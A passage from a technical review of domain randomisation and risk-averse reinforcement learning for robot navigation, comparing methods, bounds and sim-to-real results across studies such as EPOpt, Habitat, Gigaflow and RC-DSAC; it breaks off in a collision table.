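The distribution μ is rarely anybody's considered belief. This weakens the expected-utility defence of the fast policy, which assumes that the developer really believes weak brakes have a probability of 1% and has set the collision cost correctly. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, note that the original form of the method uses broad, uniform ranges that look reasonable. If the developer adds another 100 simulators with even stronger brakes,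 the share with weak brakes halves to 0.5%, and the fast policy's lead grows even though nobody has learned anything about the real robot.

A policy with a memory may avoid the dilemma. It could brake once at low speed at the start of each run, observe how quickly the robot stops, and then choose its speed accordingly. Its return would be almost 50 with good brakes and 47 with weak ones. That beats both other policies on average, so even risk-neutral training should select it if the algorithm finds it. This works only because testing the brakes is harmless, whereas a robot can't safely test how well it survives a fall down the stairs.

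### Training on the worst simulator or the worst tenth

Worst-case training, or robust optimisation, ignores the probabilities and judges each policy by its worst simulator:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_\xi\ J_\xi(\pi)$$

In the example, worst-case training selects the slow policy, whose worst return is 47. Suppose the developer adds a simulator in which the brakes barely work, and draws it once in a million runs. The slow policy returns 10 there, while a policy that crawls everywhere returns 20 in every simulator. Worst-case training now selects the crawling policy, which returns 27 less on almost every run. The choice of policy depends on the most extreme simulator in the set, which is usually the one the developer knows least about.

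As a compromise, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) proposed in *EPOpt* to maximise the average return over the worst fraction of simulators, which is CVaR applied to simulators instead of runs. In the example, the fast policy's worst tenth consists of the one simulator with weak brakes and nine others, so its CVaR is (−100 + 9 × 50) / 10 = 35. The slow policy scores 47 and the crawling one 20. The simulator that comes up once in a million runs makes practically no difference.

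The EPOpt algorithm approximates this objective by drawing 240 simulators, doing one run in each, and updating the policy using only the worst 24 runs. It then draws another 240 simulators and repeats the process. Rajeswaran and colleagues had to begin with ordinary training on all the runs, because learning was unstable when they used only the worst ones from the start. Because each simulator gets only one run, a bad result could come from a bad simulator or from bad luck in a good one, so in practice the algorithm guards against a mixture of the two.

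They tested the algorithm on a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward. They varied its torso mass (between 3 and 9), ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, then tested each policy on a grid of these values.

| Trained on | Average return | Tenth percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average values | 1,710 | 414 |
| All simulators | 3,224 | 1,354 |
| Worst half | 3,122 | 1,196 |
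| Worst tenth | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| Worst twentieth | 2,889 | 2,633 |

Ordinary randomisation nearly doubled the average return compared with training in one simulator. Training on the worst tenth lowered that average by 5% but more than doubled the tenth percentile, which supports the view that avoiding bad outcomes need not reduce average performance much. Training on the worst half did not help, however, and training on the worst twentieth lowered both figures compared with the worst tenth. The robot's task was to hop, and its reward had no collision cost, but a fall ended the run.

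### What theory guarantees

Chen and colleagues asked how far a policy trained with domain randomisation can fall short in reality. They define the gap as the best return any policy could get in the real world minus the return the trained policy gets there. The braking example illustrates part of their argument.

Suppose the best possible return is 50 with good brakes and 47 with weak ones. The slow policy is then never more than 3 below the best. Training selects the fast policy because its average return is higher, which means its average shortfall is smaller, at 1.47. But all of that shortfall occurs in one simulator, where the fast policy is 147 below the best. In general, if some policy stays within C of the best return in each of M equally likely simulators, then domain randomisation finds a policy that stays within M × C in each. The factor M arises because a policy with an average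 shortfall of C could have all of its shortfall in one simulator. With 100 simulators and a C of 3, this guarantees a shortfall of at most 300 in each.

To make C small, Chen and colleagues construct a policy with a memory that keeps exploring and adjusts to what it observes, even if it never identifies which simulator it is in. This gives a bound for a run of H steps:

$$\text{Gap} = O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right)$$

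D is the largest expected number of steps a robot needs to get from one situation to another by the quickest route. Apart from the logarithm, the gap grows only with the square root of H, so the gap per step shrinks towards zero in long runs. If every pair of simulators also differs clearly somewhere, a policy can first identify the simulator and then act accordingly, and the gap grows even more slowly.

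The result depends on several conditions:

- One of the simulators must match the real world exactly.
- The policy must have a memory, and training must find the best policy for the randomised simulators.
- The robot must be able to get from any situation to any other in a limited time.
- The number of simulators must be finite. If it is infinite, training must have a positive probability of drawing one close to the real world, and similar simulators must give similar returns.

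The condition that the robot can always get back matters most for safety. A robot that bumps into a wall can reverse and carry on, but no sequence of actions can undo a crash that wrecks the robot or injures somebody, so the guarantee doesn't cover the most serious accidents. Chen and colleagues prove that without this condition the gap can grow in proportion to the length of the run, which is the worst possible rate.

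Even where the bound applies, it is too loose to be much use in practice. With 100 simulators, a D of 10 and hidden constants of about 1, it is smaller than the largest possible gap only for runs of more than 2.6 billion steps. Choi and colleagues' robot would need about 12 years to complete that many steps. For continuous ranges, the bound is also inversely proportional to the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one. If "close" means within a band that covers a tenth of the range for each of four properties, that probability is 1 in 10,000. Wider ranges are more likely to contain the real values, but they make a draw close to those values less likely, which weakens the guarantee.

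Later work has removed only some of these restrictions. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known bounds on the gap still require, at a minimum, that the set of actions be finite, but most robots choose speeds and turning rates from a continuous range.

Fickinger and colleagues studied a way to concentrate the distribution μ on simulators that resemble the real robot. The developer records data from the robot and chooses the μ under which those recordings are most probable. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, this distribution converges on the robot's true properties, provided that the simulator can represent them and the recordings contain enough information to identify them. If the robot never brakes hard in the recordings, the data may be equally probable with strong or weak brakes,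 and the method then can't distinguish them. Rajeswaran and colleagues had earlier used a similar method to adjust the distribution during training. They started from simulators very unlike the one they used as a stand-in for reality, and needed only 11 runs in it to find a good policy, whereas training from scratch would have taken more than 20,000.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove a bound on safety costs instead of returns. If C_ξ(π) is the expected cost of a policy in simulator ξ, its expected cost in reality satisfies

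$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\left[C_\xi(\pi)\right] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\Delta(\pi)$$

Δ(π) measures how much the simulated and real outcomes of a single step differ, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. L measures how strongly the expected cost depends on the robot's situation. At a discount factor γ of 0.99, the fraction equals 99L, so small errors per step can add up to a large difference in cost. Limiting the average cost across simulators controls only the first term.

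As and colleagues also show that simulators can mislead the algorithm even when they all closely resemble reality. Suppose that in every simulator, one action leads to a rewarding but hazardous situation 55% of the time and another does so 50% of the time, and the limit is 55%. Training selects the first action because it earns more. If the true figures are 60% and 55%, the first action breaks the limit and only the second is safe. Because all the simulators agree, changing how often training draws each one makes no difference.

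### Five simulated robots with altered bodies

Queeney and Benosman compared domain randomisation with several alternatives on five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged and a four-legged robot each walk and run. A step counted as unsafe if the cart left a permitted stretch of track, the two-legged robot's joints moved too fast, or the four-legged robot's joints bent too far. The limit was 100 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000. None of the tasks involved navigation, and none of the safety costs measured collisions.

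After training, they changed one property of each robot. They tested the pole at 75% to 125% of its normal length, the two-legged robot's torso at a third to five-thirds of its normal length, and the four-legged robot's torso at half to one and a half times its normal density. The methods all used the same constrained reinforcement learning algorithm but trained under different conditions.

Standard training used only the normal robot. One version of domain randomisation varied the property that the tests varied, but only over the middle half of the test range. Another varied a different property, either pole mass or ground friction.

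Queeney and Benosman's own method collected data from the normal robot and altered the records afterwards. It created five versions of each recorded step, with every change in the robot's state made up to 20% larger or smaller. If a joint had moved by 1 degree, for example, it might move by anything from 0.8 to 1.2 degrees in an altered version. The critic's target was a weighted average of the predictions from the five versions. The risk-averse form gave the worst version about 46% of the weight and the best about 6%, while the risk-neutral form gave each version 20%.

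The last method, adversarial training, came closest to worst-case training. On 5% of training steps, a second network took over the controls and chose actions to maximise cost.

| Training | Limit met | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal robot only | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Randomisation, property varied in the tests | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Randomisation, different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
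| Altered records, risk-neutral | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Altered records, risk-averse | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Rewards and costs are relative to standard training. The first column shows how often the policies kept to the limit across all tasks and test settings.

Varying the right property raised the share within the limit by 25 points, but varying the wrong one raised it by only 4, which Queeney and Benosman describe as little benefit. By that standard, the 4-point advantage of their risk-averse method over well-chosen randomisation (80% against 76%) is also small. Each method had only 25 trained policies, five for each of five tasks, so a single policy that was safe in every test setting instead of in none could account for a 4-point difference.

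The advantage of risk aversion is clearer in the costs, which were 29% lower with the risk-averse method than with well-chosen randomisation, while rewards were about 5% lower. But the two methods differ in more than risk aversion, since randomisation trained on many robots and the risk-averse method trained on altered data from a single robot. Comparing Queeney and Benosman's method with and without risk aversion isolates the effect better. Adding risk aversion raised the share within the limit from 74% to 80% and lowered the cost by 24%, with slightly higher rewards. This is evidence that risk aversion helped without reducing performance, but it helped much less than training on some suitable variation, which had already raised the share from 51% to 74%.

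Despite the poor result for the wrong property, randomisation can sometimes help with properties that the developer left out. In one experiment, Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the mass of their hopping robot fixed, varied only the other three properties, and trained on the worst tenth. The policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though the range was narrower than when training also varied the mass.

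### More obstacle courses

The most direct evidence on navigation comes from *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which randomised the layout of obstacles instead of the physics. A simulated four-wheeled robot had 80 seconds to follow a 10-metre route through a cramped obstacle course without touching anything. The objective was the average return over all the training courses. The reward was 20 for arriving, 1 for each metre of progress and −4 for a collision, so a crash halfway scored about 1, slightly more than staying parked.

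As the number of training courses rose from 5 to 250, the policies' success rate on 50 unfamiliar courses rose from 43% to 74%. A failure could be a collision or running out of time, so the increase doesn't directly measure a reduction in collisions.

With 250 courses, a gap of about 5 points remained between familiar and unfamiliar courses, which Xu and colleagues present as a limitation of simple domain randomisation. The policy also failed about 20% of the time on courses from its own training set, although Xu and colleagues had checked that every course was solvable. Adding more courses might close the 5-point gap, but it would not obviously reduce the failures on familiar ones. Optimising an average can leave such failures in place, because a policy can fail on a few hard courses and still have a high average. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened or whether the algorithm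 failed to find a better policy.

They also compared other methods on the same 50 test courses. The policies in the first three rows trained on 50 courses, while the two classical planners follow hand-written rules.

| Method | Success | Time per successful run |
|---|---|---|
| Standard policy | 65% | 7.5 s |
| Constrained policy | 74% | 8.6 s |
| Planning with a learned model | 70% | 24.7 s |
| Classical planner (DWA) | 82% | 35.6 s |
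| Classical planner (TEB) | 70% | 26.9 s |

The constrained policy, trained with the Lagrangian method on 50 courses, did as well as a standard policy trained on 250. It was no better than the standard policy on the training courses, so the constraint seems to have improved its performance on unfamiliar ones, though its runs took about one second longer. Its failed runs also lasted longer, averaging 16 seconds instead of 8. The most successful method was DWA, a planner from the 1990s, but it took more than four times as long as the standard and constrained policies.

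Finally, Xu and colleagues tested six systems on a real robot, with three trials in each of three places. The policy trained on 250 courses succeeded in all nine trials, and the same kind of policy trained on 50 courses succeeded in two. DWA succeeded in eight, a policy with a short memory in seven, and the constrained policy in six. The difference between nine and two is too large to be plausibly due to chance, which suggests that simulation understated the value of more varied training. But by the same calculation as for clean test runs, nine successes in nine trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. None of the three places contained moving obstacles.

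### Within the limit in simulation, over it in reality

As and colleagues tested domain randomisation on two real robots with explicit safety limits. One was a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a target among fixed obstacles, and the other was a four-legged robot that followed speed and direction commands. The four-legged robot's cost counted the time steps at which any joint came too close to the end of its range, where the legs can hit each other.

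On both robots, the policies trained with domain randomisation stayed within the limit in simulation but far exceeded it in reality. The same thing happened in six simulated tasks whose test versions differed from anything in training. One of these was a navigation task from the Safety Gym benchmark.

The remedy that As and colleagues propose penalises disagreement between simulators. At each training step, the program tries the same action in several randomly drawn simulators and measures how much the results differ. It multiplies this difference by a constant and adds it to the cost, so the policy learns to avoid situations where the simulators disagree. With this penalty, both robots stayed within their limits. The four-legged robot performed its task about as well as before, and the car performed better, because without the penalty it drove so fast that it often overshot the target.

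The developer still has to choose the constant, and As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value and lowering it during trials on the real robot until the cost is close to the limit. They report that the first trials were already safe. But some of the final policies' performance comes from real-world feedback, which ordinary domain randomisation doesn't use.

As and colleagues also tried Queeney and Benosman's risk-averse method on the four-legged robot. It followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell over in the rest. They suspect it failed because it was trained in a single simulator, and suggest combining it with domain randomisation. Applying a risk-averse objective to artificially altered data apparently did not make up for the lack of realistic variation.

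For the car, they tested whether strengthening the usual safeguards would be enough. In simulation, they widened the range of a setting that controls how fast the car can drive, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still exceeded the cost limit. The policy had trained on a simplified model of the car and was tested on a more realistic one that included tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour. Randomising the setting could make the simplified car faster or slower but could not make its tyres slip. On the real car, they kept the original randomisation and lowered the cost limit in training to zero, which reduced the cost but did not bring it below the intended limit.

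## Errors that the simulator does not contain

In the simulator used by As and colleagues, the car's tyres could not slip at any setting, because the simulator had no equation for slipping. Let T_ξ be the rule by which a simulator with settings ξ turns a situation and an action into the next situation, and let T_real be the corresponding rule in the real world. If the simulator only has a wrong value for friction or mass, some ξ makes T_ξ equal to T_real, and a wide enough range of settings will include it, but if a mechanism is missing or false, no ξ makes them equal.

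Suppose a depth camera one metre from a glass door returns five metres, the distance to the wall behind it. The simulated camera always measures the distance to the nearest surface, with random errors of up to 5%, so it would return between 0.95 and 1.05 metres. A developer could widen the errors until five metres became possible, but the simulated camera would then be nearly useless. Random errors would also scatter across the image, whereas real glass produces a steady, door-sized patch of wrong readings.

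Aljalbout and colleagues give other examples in their survey. Simulators often reduce contact between objects to single points or springs, and they rarely model batteries, whose voltage drops when the robot accelerates hard. Simulated people usually follow fixed paths with a few basic reactions to the robot, which a policy can exploit. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, for instance, the policy may learn to drive straight at them, and varying their walking speed won't correct this.

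Randomising something simple during training can still make a policy tolerant of a mechanism it was not trained on. Sisask and colleagues trained their cars with basic physics and then tested them in CARLA, where steering and acceleration respond in more complicated ways. At first the cars steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. They fixed this by multiplying each car's steering and acceleration by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1 during training. The policy learned to correct its course when the car did not respond as expected, even though the factors did not reproduce CARLA's physics.

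### Harm that the penalty misses

A collision cost affects training only when the simulator registers a collision. In a simulator without glass, driving through a closed glass door is never registered as a collision, so a cost of 15,000 has no more effect there than a cost of 10. A limit on collisions fails for the same reason.

The red-light penalty in Sisask and colleagues' simulator had a gap of this kind. It applied when a car crossed the stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. Some cars learned to avoid the line by swerving into the oncoming lane, and a higher penalty would have made this detour more attractive. Of 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected in CARLA, about 16% were of this type. Most of the others arose because CARLA also penalises cars that have crossed the line but not fully entered the intersection when the light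 changes.

### Robots that learned to slide along walls

The best-documented false mechanism in robot navigation comes from Habitat, a simulator that reproduces scanned buildings and was used for a public navigation contest in 2019. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong et al., 2019) tested whether scores in the contest's simulator predicted performance on a real robot.

Kadian and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train nine policies, each for 500 million steps, to reach a point given by its distance and direction. The policies differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used for training. The real tests took place in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres, with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements. The researchers scanned each arrangement and loaded it into the Habitat simulator, so that every real run had a simulated counterpart with the same start and goal. Each policy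 drove five routes in each arrangement, three times per route. This gave 405 real runs, which took about 40 hours of robot time, and 405 simulated ones.

For each policy, they measured the success rate and SPL, a score that gives a successful run less credit the longer its path is relative to the shortest one. They calculated the correlation between simulated and real scores across the nine policies. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

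With the contest's settings, nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real-world success rates varied widely. Kadian and colleagues identified Habitat's handling of contact as the main cause. When a robot drove into a wall at an angle, the simulator moved it along the wall instead of stopping it. It also measured the distance travelled as a straight line from the old position to the new one, even where that line cut through the wall. Policies learned to use this to cut across corners. The real robot's bump sensors stopped it on contact.

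Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with and without sliding, and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. Simulation predicted reality best without sliding or movement errors.

| Test simulator | Correlation, success rate | Correlation, SPL | Pairs of policies ranked wrongly by SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest settings | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 of 36 |
| Sliding off | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 of 36 |

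These correlations are imprecise because they come from only nine policies. The usual 95% interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.75 for the first success-rate correlation and from 0.41 to 0.97 for the second, so the intervals overlap. Kadian and colleagues also chose the best of 22 settings using the same real runs on which they report the improvement. The sliding is not in doubt, but a new set of policies might show a smaller improvement.

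They write that policies that rely on sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but their results are more mixed. The table shows each policy's real-world SPL by sensor and training conditions.

| Sensor | Sliding, no movement errors | No sliding, half-size errors | No sliding, full-size errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Depth estimated from colour images | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
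| Colour camera | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The policies trained with sliding were not the worst in the real room, and the one with a colour camera clearly beat its counterparts. This may be because the room had few corners to cut. In scanned homes and offices full of furniture, switching off sliding lowered the average SPL of these three policies from 0.61 to 0.34, and that of the other six from 0.63 to 0.46. The table also provides some support for domain randomisation. For every sensor, the policy trained with full-size movement errors did better in the real room than the one trained with half-size errors, although the model of those errors was apparently not very accurate. However, each result comes from a single trained policy.

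Unlike with the glass door, Habitat registered the contact during sliding but simulated its consequence incorrectly. A penalty for each contact might therefore have discouraged sliding, but Kadian and colleagues did not vary the reward.

*Out of the Box* (2021) later confirmed the problem on real robots, where policies trained in Habitat tended to get stuck when they tried to slide along obstacles. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) switched sliding off for this reason. Sliding was still standard in the benchmark that Pham and colleagues examined in 2026.

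### From simulated homes to real ones

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger real-world test of three systems for finding an object, such as a couch or a toilet, in an unfamiliar home. Each system ran ten times in each of six homes. The end-to-end system was a single network that turned camera images into movements. The modular system built a map, used a network trained by reinforcement learning to choose where to explore, and used a conventional planner to work out the path. The classical system used the same map and planner but always explored the nearest unknown area.

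| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |

The end-to-end figures come from two versions of the system. The version that scored 77% in simulation failed all ten of its trials in a real home, so Gervet and colleagues tested a different version in the six homes. That version scored 48% in simulation and 23% in the homes, which is still a drop of about half.

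Gervet and colleagues compared four versions of a policy in one home. Their simulated success rates were 77%, 71%, 61% and 48%, and their real successes, out of ten, were 0, 0, 1 and 3. The last version learned only by imitation, while the other three also had reinforcement learning in the simulator. Gervet and colleagues conclude that this extra training can overfit to simulation. That is plausible, but the only comparison that isolates its effect is 3 successes against 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

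Differences between simulated and real camera images explain most of the loss in performance. A network trained on simulated images to outline objects scored 0.45 on a standard accuracy measure in simulation and 0.10 on real images. The modular system avoided this problem because its exploration network used only the map, which looks much the same in simulation and reality. Randomising the simulated images might also help, but Gervet and colleagues say that whether this can work for entire houses is an open problem.

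The modular system's failures are more relevant to rare accidents. It failed six times in 60 real runs, five times because of the depth camera. For example, mirrors and television screens reflected the camera's signal, or errors made an open doorway look blocked. The simulator assumed perfect depth measurements, so none of these failures could occur there. Misidentified objects caused more than half of the system's failures in simulation but none in the real runs. A developer who had worked through the simulated failures would have fixed the wrong problems, even though the system's success rates in simulation and reality were fairly close.

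Simulators have since become much better at predicting average scores, at least for robots that handle objects. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real results for picking things up. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 across 22 robot-task pairs, with no simulated score differing from the real one by more than 0.11. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) cautions that such correlations can be unstable when policies have similar real success rates, and that they don't directly measure whether the simulator ranks policies correctly. A simulator could also leave out a collision that happens once in 10,000 runs and still have a correlation close to 1, because that collision changes the average success rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

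### 1.6 billion simulated kilometres

The strongest evidence that simulation can be enough comes from Gigaflow. Cusumano-Towner et al., at Apple, trained its policy by self-play for 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. One network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, and it learned without recordings of human driving.

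The reward was 1 for each waypoint. A collision subtracted α + 0.1v, where v is the speed in metres per second, and leaving the road had a similar penalty. The program drew α at random between 0 and 3 for each road user, so some drove cautiously and others hardly avoided collisions. Each could observe its own α but not the others'. Even at the maximum α, a collision at 10 metres per second subtracted only 4, the reward for four waypoints.

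Much else varied too:

| Property | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Maps | 128 stretched, skewed or mirrored versions of 8 CARLA maps |
| Road users per map | 1 to 150 |
| Length and width | 0.8 to 7 m and 0.8 to 3 m |
| Response to throttle and steering | 0.8 to 1.25 times normal |
| Top speed | 13 to 30 m/s |
| Drivers who sometimes fail to see other vehicles | up to 5% |
| Drivers who sometimes brake without warning | up to 10% |

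Gigaflow's randomisation is wider than most domain randomisation, but easier in one respect, because the policy receives its own vehicle's size and response as inputs. In a real car, somebody would have to measure these. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises Gigaflow for its synthetic maps and uniform vehicle dynamics. The second criticism is only partly fair, because the settings vary even though every road user follows the same equations of motion.

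Cusumano-Towner et al. tested the policy in three other simulators without further training, and it beat the best specialised system in each. In Waymax, which recreates scenes that Waymo's cars recorded on real roads, the policy had collisions in 187 of 44,097 eight-second scenes, or about 0.4%, compared with 4.6% for a system trained to imitate human drivers. The developers reviewed all 187 and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In nuPlan, which also uses recorded scenes, they counted 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes and blamed none on the policy. These simulators had unfamiliar street layouts, hidden obstacles and faulty traffic-light data, so broad training evidently prepared the policy for some errors that nobody had modelled in detail.

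The figure of 3 million kilometres between incidents comes from an easier test, in which all the traffic consisted of copies of the policy with α set to 3. The developers also removed the random errors in vehicle movement, let the cars make decisions about 15 times a second instead of three, and made each vehicle appear 10 cm larger on every side. In Waymax, the policy had five avoidable collisions in 98 hours of driving, or about one every 20 hours, compared with one incident in 17.5 years in the easier test. The recorded scenes in Waymax are probably busier than ordinary driving, so this comparison exaggerates the gap, but it shows how much an incident rate depends on the traffic. Cusumano-Towner et al. cite an average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States, but that figure comes from real roads, so the comparison does not show that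 the policy is safer.

The policy also did not encounter people who could respond to it. In Waymax and nuPlan, a simple formula controlled the other vehicles, and nuPlan's pedestrians repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, although the abstract describes the policy as driving among human drivers. Cusumano-Towner et al. say that all their work took place in simulation, and that developers will need methods for transferring such policies before anyone can make claims about the physical world.

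Once the policy rarely crashed, rare software errors caused most of the remaining incidents. Some were gaps in the road surface less than a millimetre wide, where the simulator recorded a car as having left the road. The developers found these errors by watching recordings of incidents. They could not have found a mechanism that the simulator lacked in this way, because it would cause no incidents in simulation.

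### Conventions that only the policy follows

Self-play can also create false assumptions about other drivers. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide unless one gave way. Both cars followed the same policy and never collided. But in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, even though the car on the side road had a yield line. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene.

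The cars had evidently developed their own convention for deciding who goes first. A human on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and might not brake. No collision cost would correct this during self-play, because the cars don't collide as long as they all follow the convention. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call such conventions "alien" and add a small amount of human driving data to training. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour.

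Sisask and colleagues tried to build a system like Gigaflow for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, but did not match its results. Their better policy collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenes. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on far less driving, at most 630 years, so scale may account for much of the difference. They consider their collision rates too high for real roads.

Other robots trained mainly in simulation have worked in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues cite drones that beat human champions at racing and four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain, and Xu and colleagues' policy completed all nine of its real trials. These successes show that a simulator need not be perfect. But they mostly concern a robot's own movement, where the physics is well understood and nobody steps in the way. On public roads, developers add further protection. PlusAI (2026),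 which develops self-driving lorries, trains its driving policy by self-play and uses a separate safety layer to check each proposed path for collisions before the lorry follows it.

### Testing for unfamiliar conditions

Another approach is to check, before deployment, whether real conditions resemble those in training. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, do this with several critics, which learn to agree about familiar conditions and disagree about unfamiliar ones. Their method, UARL, works as follows:

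1. Train a policy and its critics on data from the ordinary simulator, together with data from a version in which one property, such as the robot's mass, varies more widely.
2. Record some data on the real robot while it runs an older policy known to be safe.
3. Give these recordings to the critics and measure how much their predictions differ.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, treat the wider range as familiar, add a still wider one as the unfamiliar case, retrain and check again. Otherwise, deploy the policy.

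The disagreement comes from an extra term in the critics' training. On familiar data, each critic minimises the squared difference between its prediction Q and the usual target y, which is the reward plus the discounted next prediction. On data from the wider range, it also minimises

$$\lambda \exp\left(-\frac{(Q-y)^2}{2\delta^2}\right)$$

This term is largest when a critic's prediction equals its target, so each critic learns to predict a value that differs from its target. With δ set to 0.01, an error of 0.03 reduces the term by 99%. The term doesn't specify the direction of the error, so different critics err in different ways.

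After ANYmal, a four-legged robot, was trained with its mass varied by up to 1 kg either way, the critics disagreed too much on the recordings. Danesh and colleagues widened the range to 3 kg and retrained briefly, and the recordings then passed. They widened the range for ground friction in the same way. The robot then completed every 60-second walking trial on concrete, carpet and polished stone with a 3 kg load. The final mass range was narrower than the simulator's default of 5 kg, which reduces the risk of making the policy needlessly cautious.

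Danesh and colleagues say that the first check correctly blocked deployment, but they did not run the rejected policy on the robot, so it might have walked just as well. In a simulated test, they ran the policies at each stage and found that returns rose as disagreement fell. Both should improve as the training range widens, so this doesn't show that the check can tell a safe policy from an unsafe one at the same stage. They also state a theorem that any change in a simulator's settings must change the correct predictions by at least a proportional amount. That cannot be true in general, since changing the weight of a box that the robot never touches doesn't change the correct predictions.

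The simulator already contained mass and friction. If a mechanism is missing, widening the range may never bring the critics into agreement. Danesh and colleagues recommend stopping in that case and re-examining the randomisation or the recordings. The method can warn a developer that something is wrong, but it can't supply the missing physics. It also needs representative recordings. If the robot met no glass doors while recording, the method would give no warning about them. Even if it did meet one, the depth readings might look just like those from an open corridor, and the critics' estimates would probably agree, as if the way were clear.

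## A direct comparison of risk-neutral and risk-averse navigation policies

Choi and colleagues changed what the policy maximises, rather than trying to repair the simulator, and then counted collisions. Their experiment is the paper's evidence that risk-neutral training neglects avoidable harm, and it includes the paper's only comparison between risk aversion and a higher collision cost.

### A critic that learns quantiles

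The method is called risk-conditioned distributional soft actor-critic (RC-DSAC). It extends the algorithm from *DSAC* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which combined soft actor-critic (SAC) with a critic that learns the return distribution.

The critic takes an observation, a proposed action and a number u between 0 and 1, and estimates the u-quantile of the return instead of the average. During training, the algorithm compares this estimate with a sampled return. It raises the estimate with weight u if the return is higher, and lowers it with weight 1 − u if the return is lower. For the 0.1 quantile, the downward weight is nine times the upward weight, so the estimate settles where nine in ten returns lie above it.

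In the original two-route example, a run through the passage returns 12 if it succeeds and −88 if the robot collides, which happens in 1% of runs. For the 0.005 quantile, the successful runs push the estimate up with a total strength of 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00495, while the collisions push it down with 0.01 × 0.995 = 0.00995, so it falls until it reaches −88. The balance depends on how many results lie on each side of the estimate, not on how far away they are. A cap on large corrections almost removes the effect of a rare collision on an ordinary critic's average, but it distorts the quantile estimate much less, although the critic still needs some collisions to learn from.

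As before, a "result" is the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next situation. The algorithm compares each of several quantiles of that prediction with several quantiles for the current situation, so information about the whole distribution passes back step by step.

### A policy with a caution setting

The actor then needs a rule for turning quantiles into a score for each action. Choi and colleagues use

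$$\text{score} = \int_0^1 q\bigl(\psi_\beta(u)\bigr)\,du$$

where q is the quantile function that the critic has learned, β is the caution setting, and ψ is a function that shifts attention towards the low quantiles. They tried two such functions. With ψ(u) = βu, the score is CVaR at level β, so β = 1 is the risk-neutral setting.

The other function is a power law, for β of 0 or less:

$$\psi_\beta(u) = 1 - (1-u)^{1/(1+|\beta|)}$$

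Bodnar, Li and colleagues (2019) had tried the power law on robot arms in *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*. A result that Patel and Ruszczyński (2026) prove for costs in *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* gives the formula a simple meaning. At β = −1, the score is the average result of drawing two returns at random and keeping the worse one. At β = −2, it is the average of the worst of three. For the passage, the chance that at least one of two runs includes a collision is 1.99%, so the score at β = −1 is 12 − 1.99 = 10.01. The detour scores higher, at 10.5. CVaR at level 0.5 gives the passage almost the same score, 10.0, but it ignores the better half of the returns, whereas the power law gives every return some weight.

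Ma and colleagues' algorithm trains a separate policy for each caution level. In RC-DSAC, both the actor and the critic receive the caution level, β, as an input, and the program draws a new β for each training run. It first expands β into a set of cosine values, because a single number is too little input for the network. One network learns to drive at every level of caution, so an operator can change the level without retraining. NAVER LABS suggests very cautious driving around small children and fast driving in parts of a warehouse that only robots enter.

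### Results in simulation

Each policy was trained in 500 random layouts and then tested ten times in each of 50 unfamiliar ones, with the same starts and goals for all policies. The comparison used two sensor arrangements, one with a narrow field of view and one with sparse, low-cost sensors.

Besides plain SAC and single-level DSAC policies, Choi and colleagues included a policy with an adjustable collision cost, taken from their earlier work on robots that adapt to their users. It learns like SAC but takes the weight of the collision cost as an input. During training, the weight varied between 0.1 and 2 times the standard cost. They tested the policy at 1, 1.5 and 2 times that cost.

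The table shows the average number of collisions per run.

| Policy | Narrow view | Sparse sensors |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.76 | 1.62 |
| Adjustable cost, doubled | 1.58 | 0.81 |
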